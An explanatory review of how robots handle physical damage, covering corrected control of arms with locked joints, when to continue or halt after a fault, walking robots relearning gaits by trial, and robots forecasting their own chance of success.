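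Corrected commands provide better evidence of what an arm can still do. Jo and colleagues built J-PARC, which adds a learned correction to the commands that move the hand in each of three directions. To train it, they ran a healthy arm and a faulty arm from the same starting point. Wherever the faulty arm's hand strayed more than 2 cm from the healthy path, they taught the correction to steer it back. With the third joint locked, J-PARC raised π0.5's success rate from 37.5% to 56.1%. The lock was the same in both tests, so in many of the failed attempts the arm could have done the task.

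CAPABLE's results also suggest this. In an initial screening with the third joint locked, the uncorrected VLA never succeeded on 16 of the 28 tasks. CAPABLE's average success rate was 59.3%. Even if it always succeeded on the other 12 tasks, it would need to succeed in about 29% of its attempts at those 16 to reach that average.

Some faults make a task impossible. When the second joint, which mainly moves the arm up and down, was locked, every method Jo and colleagues tried scored 0%. Even extensive training on hand corrections is unlikely to restore a vertical movement that the remaining joints cannot make. Across all seven joints, J-PARC averaged 55.2%, compared with 48.4% for π0.5 alone.

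In another of their tests, they locked a joint for part of the task, then released it and let the policy continue with a fully working arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy recovered. By the time they released it, the arm was in a position unlike any in the training data, and unlocking the joint did not move the arm back. A fault that disappears by itself can still make a task fail if nothing responds while it lasts.

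### Does it help to know which joint failed?

Jo and colleagues tested a conventional correction method that was given the identity of the locked joint. At each step, it searched for the movement of the other joints that would bring the hand closest to the VLA's target. Average success fell slightly, from 48.4% to 46.8%. The method reduced the error at each step but did not account for where the arm would end up many steps later, and small remaining errors could still carry it into positions the VLA could not handle.

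DEFT uses the same kind of information to plan the whole movement. Briscoe-Martinez, Gautam and colleagues (*Moving On, Even When You're Broken*, 2026) give it each joint's remaining range and speed, along with the arm's starting and final positions. DEFT starts with a random path and refines it in 25 steps, forcing every joint back within its limits at each step. In simulations with one to seven impaired joints, it produced a valid path for 99.6% of free movements, compared with 42.4% for a classical planner. For straight movements with the hand held level, as in pushing a drawer, it produced a valid path for 46.4%, compared with the classical planner's 30.9%, though some of those movements may have been impossible.

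In CAPABLE's main test, DEFT was given both the fault and the correct goal positions, but it beat CAPABLE by only 3.5 points on the unseen joint and did 17 points worse on the joints CAPABLE had trained with. The two systems work so differently that this comparison shows little about the value of a diagnosis in general, but it suggests that not all of CAPABLE's remaining failures come from failing to identify the fault.

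DEFT also needs a person or another system to measure a failed joint before it can plan around the failure. The researchers leave real-time fault detection for future work.

Some of that information may come directly from the motors. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, use motor temperature, current and voltage to correct a frozen policy's commands. Their system, TeAR, leaves commands unchanged when all the readings are normal, which avoids the harm that other correction methods cause to healthy robots. When a real arm's shoulder was hot, it lifted an object in 17 of 20 trials with TeAR and 15 of 20 without. When both the shoulder and wrist were hot, it succeeded in 17 trials with TeAR and 14 without.

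These readings can reveal stress before the motion goes visibly wrong, but software still needs a model of how a temperature such as 60°C affects a particular motor. When Sagar and Senanayake changed the effect of temperature in simulation, TeAR's advantage shrank to about six points and could have been due to chance. A history of states and commands does not guarantee a useful estimate either, since an RMA-style controller did worse than no correction in their main comparison.

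### Continuing or halting

Industrial safety standards generally require a robot to stop when it detects a fault. Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues call this "fail-freeze" and argue for "fail-active" robots that keep working with whatever ability remains. Their best examples are two Mars rovers. A shoulder motor on Opportunity first stalled in November 2005, and engineers kept the arm in use for years by changing the motor's voltage and how the arm folded away. Curiosity's drill took no samples for about eighteen months, until engineers devised a new way to drill.

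These examples support using a machine again after its fault has been assessed, but not running the affected part during the assessment. In both cases, that part stayed idle while people on Earth worked out what the damaged machine could still do. The wait meant lost scientific work, but stopping endangered nobody.

Where a spare part and people to fit it are available, repair is better than accepting something like a 59% success rate. On 27 May 2026, a wrist joint of Canadarm2, the International Space Station's robotic arm, drew too much current and did not move as expected, according to NASA's *U.S. Spacewalk 95* (2026). Two astronauts removed it on 30 June. NASA's *Spacewalkers Continuing Canadarm2 Robotic Arm Repairs* (2026) explains that the replacement was already attached to the station, and CBS News' *Spacewalkers successfully replace broken "wrist" joint in space station's robot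 arm* (2026) reported that the operation restored the arm to full working order.

Whether 59% is good enough depends on what the other 41% of attempts do. Let $s$ be the chance of success, $B$ the benefit of finishing now instead of stopping for repair, $h$ the share of failed attempts that break something and $D$ the cost of the damage. Continuing is the better choice only if

$$s\,B > (1-s)\,h\,D$$

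If one failed attempt in ten breaks something, continuing at CAPABLE's 59.3% success rate is worthwhile as long as the harm from a breakage is less than about 15 times the benefit of finishing. At the uncorrected VLA's 24.8% success rate, the limit is about 3 times. CAPABLE therefore makes continuing reasonable for a wider range of jobs, such as clearing plastic bowls from a table with nobody nearby, but continuing would still be a bad choice for an arm holding a glass over someone's lap.

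Nobody has measured $h$, and LIBERO counts a plate left on the table and a plate thrown against the wall as the same failure. Jo and colleagues tested locks on only two joints of a real arm, partly because repeated trials with the other joints could have damaged it. On those two joints, the uncorrected policy failed every trial, while J-PARC succeeded in most.

CAPABLE describes no rule for giving up. The system computes a correction at every step, even when the task has become impossible, and the VLA keeps supplying the rest of the command. Two parts of its training might provide a warning. One is the prediction of the next movement. If the arm repeatedly moves differently from what CAPABLE predicts, its self-model is wrong. The other is a pair of networks that learn to estimate future reward, which here depends only on success. These networks are discarded after training. Both signals would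 need testing before a robot could rely on them to stop, since a network can perfectly predict that a stalled joint won't move while the task fails.

A simple limit on the difference between commanded and actual movement would not be enough. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot tightening a cap, where resistance is normal once the threads engage but may indicate a fault before then. The same problem would arise when an arm pulls on a stiff drawer, because its joints also move less than commanded.

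Trying again does not solve the problem either. If each attempt had an independent 59% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 93% of the time, but a locked joint stays locked and may cause the same failure again. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, notes that a retreat can restore the arm's position while leaving displaced objects where they are. It also lists stopping rules used in existing systems, including a fixed number of attempts, handing the task to a person and retrying only under specified conditions. Each extra attempt adds a chance of damage, so an operator should set the limit on attempts from $h$ and $D$ as well as the success rate.

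Continuing the task can also make the fault worse. In one simulated run with motors under heat and current stress, TeAR raised a command from 0.497 to the maximum of 1.000. That run succeeded, but driving a hot motor harder tends to heat it further, and Sagar and Senanayake do not claim their method is safe under stress. An engineer who uses such a correction needs a separate temperature limit that the correction cannot override.

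In DEFT's hardware tests, with the ranges of all seven joints reduced, a classical planner found no way to put an object in a drawer in any of ten trials, so it produced no motion to execute. The task was still possible, since DEFT completed all ten trials. A version of DEFT without the fault information completed six, and its failures included jerky movements and dropped objects. The classical planner's mistake wasted time, whereas a dropped object may not be recoverable. A system that corrects every command has no equivalent of "no plan found", so its designers have to add one.

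After a joint fails, an arm bolted to a bench should probably stop, hold still and measure what it can still do before deciding whether to continue. If no technician is nearby, it might then use a corrected policy for an easier task, such as lowering the plate onto the nearest clear surface. None of these experiments tested this approach, because they scored the robots on completing the original task.

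## Damaged walking robots that relearn how to move

A robot arm with a failed joint can stop and measure what it can still do. A walking robot that has lost part of a leg may have to do the same, because its old gait (the repeating pattern of its leg movements) may barely move it. The RMA controller adapts within a second without trials, but its training included varied loads, motors and ground, and never a missing leg.

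Since 2006, researchers have built robots that find a new gait after damage by experimenting with their own movements. The time this takes has fallen from hours to about a minute, mainly because computers now do most of the searching in simulation before the robot is damaged. But each experiment still requires the damaged robot to move, and the fastest methods did little to account for the further damage a fall might cause.

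### Testing what the models disagree about

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. According to Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, it kept 15 self-models, each a different guess about how its parts fitted together. It chose movements that would show which guesses were wrong.

Suppose the robot has lost part of its right leg and is down to three candidates, in which the lower half of that leg is 10, 5 or 0 cm long. One cycle would go like this:

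1. **Predict.** The software simulates two possible movements in each model. Swinging the left leg tilts the body by 4° in all three. Pressing the right leg down tilts it by 12°, 6° or 0°.
2. **Choose.** The first movement would reveal nothing about the damage because the models agree on it. The software picks the second.
3. **Measure.** The robot presses its right leg down, and its sensors record a tilt of 7°.
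4. **Select.** The three predictions were wrong by 5°, 1° and 7°. The software keeps the 5 cm model, discards the other two, and makes slightly altered copies of the survivor, with lengths of 4 and 6 cm.

The next cycle looks for a movement that distinguishes between 4, 5 and 6 cm. After 16 movements, the robot used the most accurate model to search for a gait in simulation, then walked with that gait.

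After part of a leg broke off, the robot's estimate of the remaining length was wrong by 2.2 cm on average when it chose movements this way, compared with 5.6 cm when it moved at random. But even before the damage, it found the right arrangement of limbs in only 13 of 30 attempts. The process was also slow. According to Scientific American, the researchers left 20 minutes between movements, so 16 movements took about five hours.

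Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, rebuilt the method for a six-legged robot with 18 motors. A run took about 250 minutes and never produced a working gait for any of the three kinds of damage they tested. Some of the models had the wrong body shape. In other cases, a gait that worked in the model failed on the floor, a common problem known as the reality gap. Koos and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their robot was more complicated than the original, so a better version might have done more. Still, these results are a poor sign for using the method on a robot that needs to move again soon.

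### Keeping the old model and learning where it fails

Koos and colleagues' own method, T-Resilience, kept the robot's simulation of its intact body unchanged after damage and learned which of the simulation's predictions were still accurate. A gait that depends on a missing leg will move the robot much less far than the simulation predicts, but a gait that keeps that leg off the ground in simulation should work about as well as before. The software therefore searched for gaits that were fast in simulation and likely to behave the same way in reality.

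The search went through 1,000 generations of 100 simulated gaits. Every 40 generations, the robot tried one of the current gaits for three seconds and compared the distance it covered with the simulated distance. The software learned from these 25 tests to estimate the simulation's error for untried gaits, based on when each foot touched the ground. A run took about 20 minutes, including six minutes of experiments on the robot.

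Using its standard gait, the robot walked 78 cm in three seconds when intact, but at most 26 cm with any of the five kinds of damage. The gaits that T-Resilience found typically covered between 30 and 65 cm. Comparing results with the simulation also guarded against bad measurements. Some gaits made the robot's camera software greatly overestimate the distance travelled, which led a simpler search method to choose them. T-Resilience avoided them because the measured distance did not match the prediction.

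The robot performed worst with a missing hind leg. About half of the 25 tests tipped the robot, and the software did not use their results, so those tests put the robot at risk without helping it learn.

### A map of 13,000 gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes Intelligent Trial and Error, a method that does nearly all of the search for gaits before the robot is damaged. It gives the robot a map of gaits that a computer has worked out for its intact body.

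The map describes a gait by six numbers, the fraction of time each of the six feet spends on the ground. Rounding each number to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 gives 5⁶, or 15,625, kinds of gait. To fill the map, the computer repeatedly picked a gait already in it, changed it at random and simulated the result. It kept the new gait if it was the first of its kind or faster than the stored one. After 40 million simulations, which took two weeks, the map held about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

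The adaptation starts when the robot's performance drops by an amount that somebody has set in advance. The robot walks for five seconds with the gait that has the highest predicted speed, measures how far it got, and then revises its expectations for the whole map:

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\,(\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{s})$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the new expected speed of gait $x$ and $P(x)$ is its speed in the original simulation. The list $\mathbf{m}$ holds the measured speeds of the gaits tried so far, and $\mathbf{s}$ holds their simulated speeds, so $\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{s}$ is how much each measured speed differed from the simulation. The list $\mathbf{k}$ gives the similarity between gait $x$ and each gait tried. The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ gives the similarity of the tried gaits to one another, with a small allowance for measurement noise, and stops two near-identical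 tests from counting double. The robot starts from the simulated speed of gait $x$ and corrects it using the differences measured for similar gaits.

After one test, the rule is roughly simulated speed plus similarity times surprise. Suppose a leg has broken and the first gait, A, keeps that leg on the ground 75% of the time. The map predicts 0.32 m/s, but the robot reaches only 0.10 m/s, a surprise of −0.22. The table shows the effect on two other gaits that move the remaining legs exactly as A does. The similarities come from the formula Cully and colleagues used, and the speeds are invented.

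| Gait | Broken leg on the ground | Similarity to A | Simulated speed | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% of the time | 0.75 | 0.31 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| C | Never | 0.17 | 0.26 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

After one bad test of another gait, the robot has almost ruled out gait B without trying it. It next picks the gait with the highest total of expected speed and a small bonus for uncertainty, which here is C.

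The robot stops searching when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed it still expects from any gait:

$$\max(\mathbf{m}) \ge 0.9\,\max_x \mu(x)$$

If C reaches 0.21 m/s and the robot expects no gait to exceed 0.22 m/s, it keeps C, because 0.21 is more than 90% of 0.22 (about 0.20). Bad tests lower these expectations and therefore the threshold, so a badly damaged robot accepts a speed that it would have rejected when healthy. The robot also stopped searching after 20 tests and used the best gait found so far, which happened in 2 of 240 runs.

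The next table gives median results for the real robot, with the times for the four kinds of damage pooled.

| Condition | Standard gait | New gait | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s | 24 s, 3 trials |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 66 s, 8 trials (pooled) |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s | pooled |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s | pooled |
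| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s | pooled |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 29 s, 3.5 trials |

One in twenty runs with a damaged robot took longer than 134 seconds, so the paper's headline figure of less than two minutes is typical but not guaranteed.

Learning a new gait saves time only if the robot has far enough to walk. With one leg missing, it takes 25 seconds to cover a metre with its standard gait and about 5 with the new one. If finding the new gait takes 66 seconds, the robot saves time on any journey longer than about 3.3 m. A 50 m journey would take about 5 minutes, including the learning, instead of 21.

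The map helps only if it contains a suitable movement. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of damage and 15 different maps. For 12 kinds, the arm always got close enough to drop a ball into a bin. For the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs because the movements it needed were not in the map.

It is less clear how much a robot needs a map. In simulation, the same kind of search without a map, run directly on the six-legged robot's 36 gait settings, found no working gait. But *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) reports useful results without a map on simulated soft walkers, which were built from up to 25 blocks and had some failed actuators. Nine trials improved the gait of 69 out of 75 bodies, even when each body was judged on the worse of two damage patterns. These walkers had an easier problem, since the search adjusted only the timing of each actuator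 and began from the old gait. A six-legged robot whose old gait has become useless probably still needs the map.

### Planning around obstacles while learning

Neither T-Resilience nor the gait map accounts for what is in front of the robot. If the robot is facing a wall, trying the fastest untested gait may send it into the wall. In a laboratory, someone can put the robot back in the open before the next trial.

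Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, removed the need for that person. They arranged about 1,500 actions by where each should leave the robot after three seconds, such as half a metre ahead or slightly to the left. After every action, the robot measures where it ended up and corrects its predictions for similar actions, much as Cully's robot corrects its expected speeds.

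A planner then simulates many sequences of actions towards the target. It accounts for the uncertainty of each prediction, gives a reward of 100 for reaching the target and subtracts 1,000 for hitting an obstacle. An action with an uncertain result therefore scores lower near a wall than in the open. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Because it learns while it travels, every trial can also bring it closer to the target.

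A real six-legged robot missing its right middle leg took 13 actions per target in one arena and 18 in another when its planner used learning. With the same planner but no learning, it took 28 and 25. One arena had an obstacle in the middle, and the robot tended to get stuck on it without learning. In simulation, learning restored 52 to 80% of the intact robot's performance, depending on the damage and the ground.

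The robot paused for up to a minute to plan between actions, so 13 actions could take more than ten minutes. It also needed an external motion-capture system to locate itself and the obstacles. The planner represents only the robot's position and heading, so it can steer the robot away from a wall but cannot predict that an action will tip the robot over.

### A model of the space the body occupies

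Later work returned to diagnosis, this time using cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used an arm fixed to a table instead of a walking robot. They trained a network to predict how far a point in space is from the arm's surface, given the arm's joint angles. The predicted distance is zero on the surface, so checking many points gives the shape of the whole arm in any pose.

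Five depth cameras recorded the arm in 7,888 poses as it moved at random. At about eight seconds per pose, this took more than 17 hours. The network was trained on these recordings and never received a description of the arm's parts.

After a change, the software works in three stages:

1. **Detect.** It compares the predicted shape with the shape the cameras see. A clear rise in the prediction error means that the body has changed.
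2. **Identify.** It searches for the joint angles that would make the predicted shape fit the observed one. If one of these angles stays at 90° whatever the command, that joint's motor has failed. If all of them match the commands, the motors work and the body's shape must have changed.
3. **Relearn.** It collects new examples and continues training the network.

Chen and colleagues tested this by unplugging one motor and, separately, by attaching a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The software identified both changes correctly from a single observation. Retraining the network then took 50 new examples, less than 1% of the original number, and converged in 8.13 minutes on average. The results are encouraging, but they cover only two changes, and the team left combinations of the two for later. A walking robot would also have to carry its cameras or find a mirror to see itself.

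In June 2026, *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* cut the time for relearning a body model to about a minute. The paper covers a soft actuator, a plastic lattice rolled into a tube that lengthens or shortens when a motor twists it. Because the lattice repeats, an engineer can list the places where it might break, unlike a stiff leg, which can break at any point along its length. For this actuator, there are 54 possible cuts and burns.

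Before any damage, the researchers recorded more than six hours of data from healthy, cut and burned actuators, and trained a network to predict the force an actuator produces in a given position and state of damage. The software keeps 30 representative damage states. When a real actuator is damaged, the software doesn't have to identify the cut. It looks for the mixture of those 30 predictions that best matches the forces it measures:

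$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{30} a_i \, W(p, z_i)$$

where $W(p, z_i)$ is the predicted force in position $p$ with damage state $z_i$, and the $a_i$ are the weights to be found. This is a simple linear fit, so it needs little data and no further training.

Adapting one actuator took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection, and cut the force error by 87%. Adapting a wrist with six actuators took 60 seconds of data collection and 4.5 seconds of computing. The team mounted the wrist on an ordinary robot arm, which used the wrist's force readings to slide along a curved surface. The wrist kept contact for 85% of the path both before the damage and after the damage and adaptation. Without adaptation, the damaged wrist lost contact before the end of the path. The wrist only sensed forces in this test, and an external force sensor supplied the correct values for the fit. The same approach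 might restore a soft leg's ability to sense the ground, but the robot would still have to find a new gait.

### Diagnosing the damage or finding what still works

A robot that correctly diagnoses its damage can use the same accurate model of its body for more than one task. Cully's robot learned to walk forwards quickly, but it would need more trials, and perhaps another map, to climb a step. A correct diagnosis would also help with repairs, because a technician who knows that the second motor has failed knows which part to bring.

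A diagnosis usually takes more data, though, and some of it may concern body parts that don't matter for the task. The diagnosis can also be wrong, and the error may show up only when the robot tries to walk. When Koos and colleagues tested gaits from their version of Bongard's method, some made the robot fall over or go backwards. A robot that instead searches for a gait that still works has already tested its chosen gait on its damaged body. This is a strong argument for skipping the diagnosis when a robot has one urgent task.

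The two approaches overlap. After the six-legged robot lost a middle leg, expected speeds fell across most of its map, and the remaining fast gaits barely used that leg, so an engineer could work out from the map which leg was missing. Koos and colleagues suggest that a robot first look for gaits that still work under the old model, and build a new model only if it finds none. That seems sensible when a single part has failed. If the robot has lost half its legs, the old model is probably too inaccurate to justify testing gaits based on it.

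### The risk of learning by trial

Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't make hundreds of thousands of trial movements because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff." His solution was to use fewer movements, and later methods did the same. Fewer trials reduce the risk. If each trial had a 5% chance of breaking something, the robot would get through eight trials intact 66% of the time and through 25 trials 28% of the time.

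The number of trials matters less if the trials are dangerous, and a search for a fast gait tends to include dangerous ones. Cully's robot sometimes flipped over during a trial. The camera software then gave absurd distances, which the researchers recorded as zero, so flipping over counted as no worse than standing still.

Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, measured how often this kind of search produces unsafe trials. They simulated a damaged iCub, a humanoid that costs about €250,000, learning to crawl. They counted a trial as unsafe if the total force on the robot's contact points exceeded a set limit. With Cully's method, about 29 of 30 trials were unsafe, and so were the gaits it finally chose.

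A safer version of Cully's method adds the predicted contact force to the map and multiplies each gait's expected improvement by the probability that the gait is safe. A gait with an expected improvement of 0.10 m/s and a 20% chance of being safe scores 0.02, while one with an expected improvement of 0.05 m/s and a 90% chance scores 0.045, so the robot tries the second. This cut the number of unsafe trials to fewer than 10 of 30 for three kinds of damage and to 14 for the fourth. The robot also found faster safe gaits than it did with Cully's original method.

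That is a large improvement, but ten unsafe trials may still be too many for a €250,000 robot. If each trial had a 5% chance of breaking something, the iCub would have a 60% chance of getting through all ten without a break, compared with 23% for 29 unsafe trials. The limit is also a guess about what the robot can withstand, and damage may have weakened the part it is meant to protect.

The soft walkers keep their old gait unless a trial finds a better one, but Zhang points out that this only determines which gait the robot ends up with and does not make the trials safe. The improved gaits stretched the body slightly more on average. Zhang considered a rule that would accept a new gait only if it strained the body no more than the old one did. This rule preserved 48.7% of the average improvement, but it would apply only after the robot had made all nine trials.

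| Method | What limits the physical risk | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate self-models | 16 movements, chosen for information | Small real four-legged robot |
| T-Resilience | 25 tests of three seconds | Real six-legged robot, which often tipped |
| Gait map | Typically 8 trials of five seconds | Real six-legged robot, which sometimes flipped; fixed arm |
| Gait map with force limit | Preference for gaits predicted to be safe | Simulated humanoid |
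| Reset-free Trial-and-Error | Avoidance of known obstacles | Real six-legged robot in a tracked arena; simulation |
| Nine trials without a map | Few trials; optional strain limit on the final gait | Simulated soft walkers |
| Visual self-model | No limit during random movements | Fixed arm |
| Soft-lattice adaptation | About a minute of data | Soft actuators and a wrist |

Only one of these methods tries to avoid overloading the robot during trials, and it has run only in simulation, where a fall does no damage. The real six-legged robots were low and light enough to withstand rough treatment. Koos and colleagues tried about 4,000 gaits on theirs, including many that tipped it over. These trials show that the methods can find gaits on real hardware, but they are weak evidence about a tall humanoid, for which a single fall can end the experiment.

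Researchers have also protected their robots in ways that a robot in the field could not copy. When Cully and colleagues tested an older search method on their robotic arm, the arm often hit itself, and hundreds of such collisions can wear out the gearboxes. They therefore first checked each movement in a simulation that included the damage, but a robot that has not diagnosed its damage would have no such simulation.

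For this reason, diagnosis may be the safer way to collect data. In Koos and colleagues' version of Bongard's method, each test moved only one leg, while T-Resilience tried whole gaits. A robot could begin with small, single-leg movements, rule out the gaits that depend on a broken part, and only then try to walk. Its self-model could also screen the remaining gaits for collisions. In simulated tests of Chen's visual self-model on an undamaged arm, 92 of the 95 paths classified as collision-free had no collisions. A walking robot would need a similar check for falls.

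Another option is to build a robot that keeps more of its ability to move when it breaks. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes robots made of self-sufficient modules, so a part that breaks off can keep moving by itself.

Some robots also don't have time for trials. *When Your Robot Breaks* (2019) proposes a method that weighs the risk of each experiment against the value of what it would reveal about the damage, and notes that 66 seconds of learning is far too long for an aircraft. Amazon's delivery drone would have hit the ground less than four seconds after its propellers stopped. A flying robot has to stay in the air using behaviours it already has, and can start experimenting only if that works.

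## Robots that forecast whether they will succeed

A damaged walking robot learns whether a gait works by trying it, which can cause further damage. If the robot could forecast the result, it could skip the attempts most likely to fail. Such a forecast is a form of proficiency self-assessment, in which a robot estimates how likely it is to succeed at a task before, during or after it. An estimate made beforehand helps the robot or its operator decide whether to start, and one made during the task helps them decide whether to continue. Afterwards, the robot has to determine whether it has finished. Software on Amazon's delivery drones made an error of this kind when it registered a landing 66 m above the ground.

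A robot's forecasts of its own success can be quite accurate when conditions resemble those it has met before. They have failed after changes that the engineers had not listed or the robot had not experienced.

### From assumptions to a chance of success

An engineer who writes a navigation program assumes that the wheels grip, the camera image is clear and the map is right. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) proposed assumption-alignment tracking (AAT), which checks such assumptions while the robot runs and uses the results to predict success. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) tested AAT on two more robots, one of them real.

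In the original task, a simulated robot has to drive through a maze to its charger before a deadline. One program makes a map from an overhead camera, another plans a path and another drives the wheels. The method works as follows:

1. **List the assumptions.** The mapping program assumes that the image has little noise and that only the charger is red. The planner assumes that nothing moves except the robot. The wheel controller assumes that the robot goes straight when told to.
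2. **Write a checker for each one.** At every time step, each checker returns true (1) or false (0). The software smooths the results by adding 0.3 times the old score to 0.7 times the latest result. If an assumption has always held and then fails, its score drops from 1 to 0.3 after one step and 0.09 after two.
3. **Add progress checkers.** These record the robot's average speed and how much of the distance it has covered. They can reveal trouble that no listed assumption covers.
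4. **Estimate the remaining time if all goes well.** The planner allows four seconds for each segment of the path, for turning, and adds the driving time.
5. **Find similar moments in past runs.** The software picks the 15 past moments with scores closest to the present ones. For each, it knows the ratio $\eta$ between the time the robot still needed and the time the planner had estimated.
6. **Calculate the chance of success.** Each past moment gives one forecast of the total time, and the closest moments count most. The chance of success is the weighted share of these forecasts that meet the deadline.

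The forecast from one past moment is

$$\hat{T} = t + \bar{C}\,\eta$$

where $t$ is the time already spent and $\bar{C}$ is the planner's estimate of the time remaining.

Suppose the robot has driven for 40 seconds, the deadline is 300 seconds and the camera image has just become noisy. The planner estimates that the rest of the path will take 140 seconds. To keep the example short, assume the software uses three past moments instead of 15.

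| Past moment | Difference from present scores | Weight | Ratio $\eta$ | Forecast total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 208 s |
| B | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 250 s |
| C | 3.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 390 s |

The difference between two moments is the sum of the gaps between their individual scores. Moment A might differ by 0.2 on camera noise and 0.3 on the map. Moments A and B both meet the deadline and contribute 0.5 and 0.3 to the chance of success, which is therefore 80%. With a deadline of 220 seconds, only A would meet it, and the same robot in the same condition would have a 50% chance. Someone therefore has to define success before the robot can forecast it.

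### Two ways to judge a forecast

Discriminability measures whether the robot gives higher forecasts to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. If an operator lets the robot start only when its forecast is at least 80%, lowering that threshold would let through more of the tasks that would succeed, but also more of those that would fail. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of successes let through against the share of failures let through at every threshold. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0.5 for random guessing.

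Calibration measures whether the percentages are right. Of all the tasks given an 80% chance, about 80% should succeed. To calculate the expected calibration error, an engineer sorts the forecasts into ten bins by size and compares the average forecast in each bin with the actual success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i \,\lvert A_i - B_i \rvert$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of forecasts in bin $i$, $A_i$ is their average and $B_i$ is the fraction that succeeded.

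A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Imagine 100 tasks, of which 50 succeed:

| Forecaster | Forecast for each success | Forecast for each failure | Area under the curve | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 85% | 1.0 | 45% |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0% |

Forecaster P ranks the tasks perfectly, but its forecasts are 5 points too low for the 50 tasks that succeed and 85 points too high for the 50 that fail, an average error of 45 points. An operator who requires a forecast of at least 80% would approve all 100 tasks. Forecaster Q is right that half the tasks succeed, but no threshold would help an operator choose among them. P's fault is easier to repair, because an operator who has seen some results can raise the threshold to 90% and make no mistakes.

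Calibration matters most when someone weighs the chance of success against the damage a failure would do, as in the earlier example of an arm with a locked joint. By the same calculation, an 80% chance of success justifies risking about three times as much damage as a 56% chance does.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Gautam and colleagues ran the simulated robot 41 times in each of four mazes while varying the camera noise, lens distortion, wheel speed and sideways drift. They used two mazes as past experience and tested the forecasts on the other two. Runs with more violated assumptions took longer (correlations between 0.78 and 0.89). The forecasts separated successes from failures early in the run, and to some extent before the robot had moved, because the overhead camera let the software check much of the maze at once. Forecasts based on progress alone were much worse at the start.

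The real robot was a Sawyer arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. Cao and colleagues recorded 30 runs as past experience and 30 for the test, and changed the camera's colour or brightness settings in 20 runs of each set. The pattern was similar to that in the mazes. They did not alter the arm itself, so the experiment is evidence about forecasting after a camera fault, not after a new load or a worn joint.

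Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, later scored the forecasts on both measures:

| Forecaster | Maze: area | Maze: calibration error | Sawyer: area | Sawyer: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAT | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| AAT with more past data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| AAT with Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |

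On the real arm, the original forecasts were wrong by 24 percentage points on average. Platt calibration fits a curve that converts each forecast into the success rate seen at that level. It fixed most of this error but kept the forecasts in the same order, so it could not improve the ranking.

The same paper adds a second-level model that estimates whether the first forecast is correct. It uses four inputs: how closely the present scores match past ones, how high the first forecast's confidence was, how much of the forecast time has passed, and how much of the task is complete. It scored 0.939 in the mazes and 0.948 on the Sawyer arm, with calibration errors of 0.7% and 2.6%.

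The first-level score of 0.774 measures how well the method ranks successes above failures, and the second-level score of 0.948 measures how well it ranks correct forecasts above incorrect ones. The paper presents the second score as a large improvement on the first, although they measure different things. A robot might combine the two levels. If AAT predicts success and the second-level model gives that prediction a 10% chance of being right, the robot should expect to fail. The researchers left such combinations for future work.

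When the second-level model used only the first forecast's confidence, it scored 0.567 in the mazes and 0.574 on the arm, so the robot's stated confidence alone was almost useless for telling when it was wrong. All these scores may also be somewhat too high. The 13,844 Sawyer samples are moments from what appear to be only about 60 runs, and the paper does not state whether moments from one run could fall in both the training and test sets.

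### Changes that no assumption covers

Cao and colleagues also changed the conditions partway through six runs. When they added camera noise after the robot had spent 60 seconds in a maze, the forecast based on assumptions fell immediately, but the forecast based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had done well in the first minute. AAT handles this kind of change best because the engineers had written a checker for noise and past runs contained similar amounts of it.

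In another simulation, a robot moved between the cells of a grid, and the researchers added walls near its starting point. One checker detected the new walls, but the forecast recovered as the robot kept getting closer to its goal. At about step 29, the robot began hitting a wall repeatedly. No assumption checker covered collisions, and the forecast based on assumptions did not respond until step 36. A progress checker that counted collisions responded much sooner.

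A robot may also have a checker that does not work. In one Sawyer run, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect moving objects failed, so the forecast based on assumptions still predicted success. The progress checkers recorded that the arm had moved no blocks, and within 30 to 40 seconds the forecast based on them was that the robot would probably fail.

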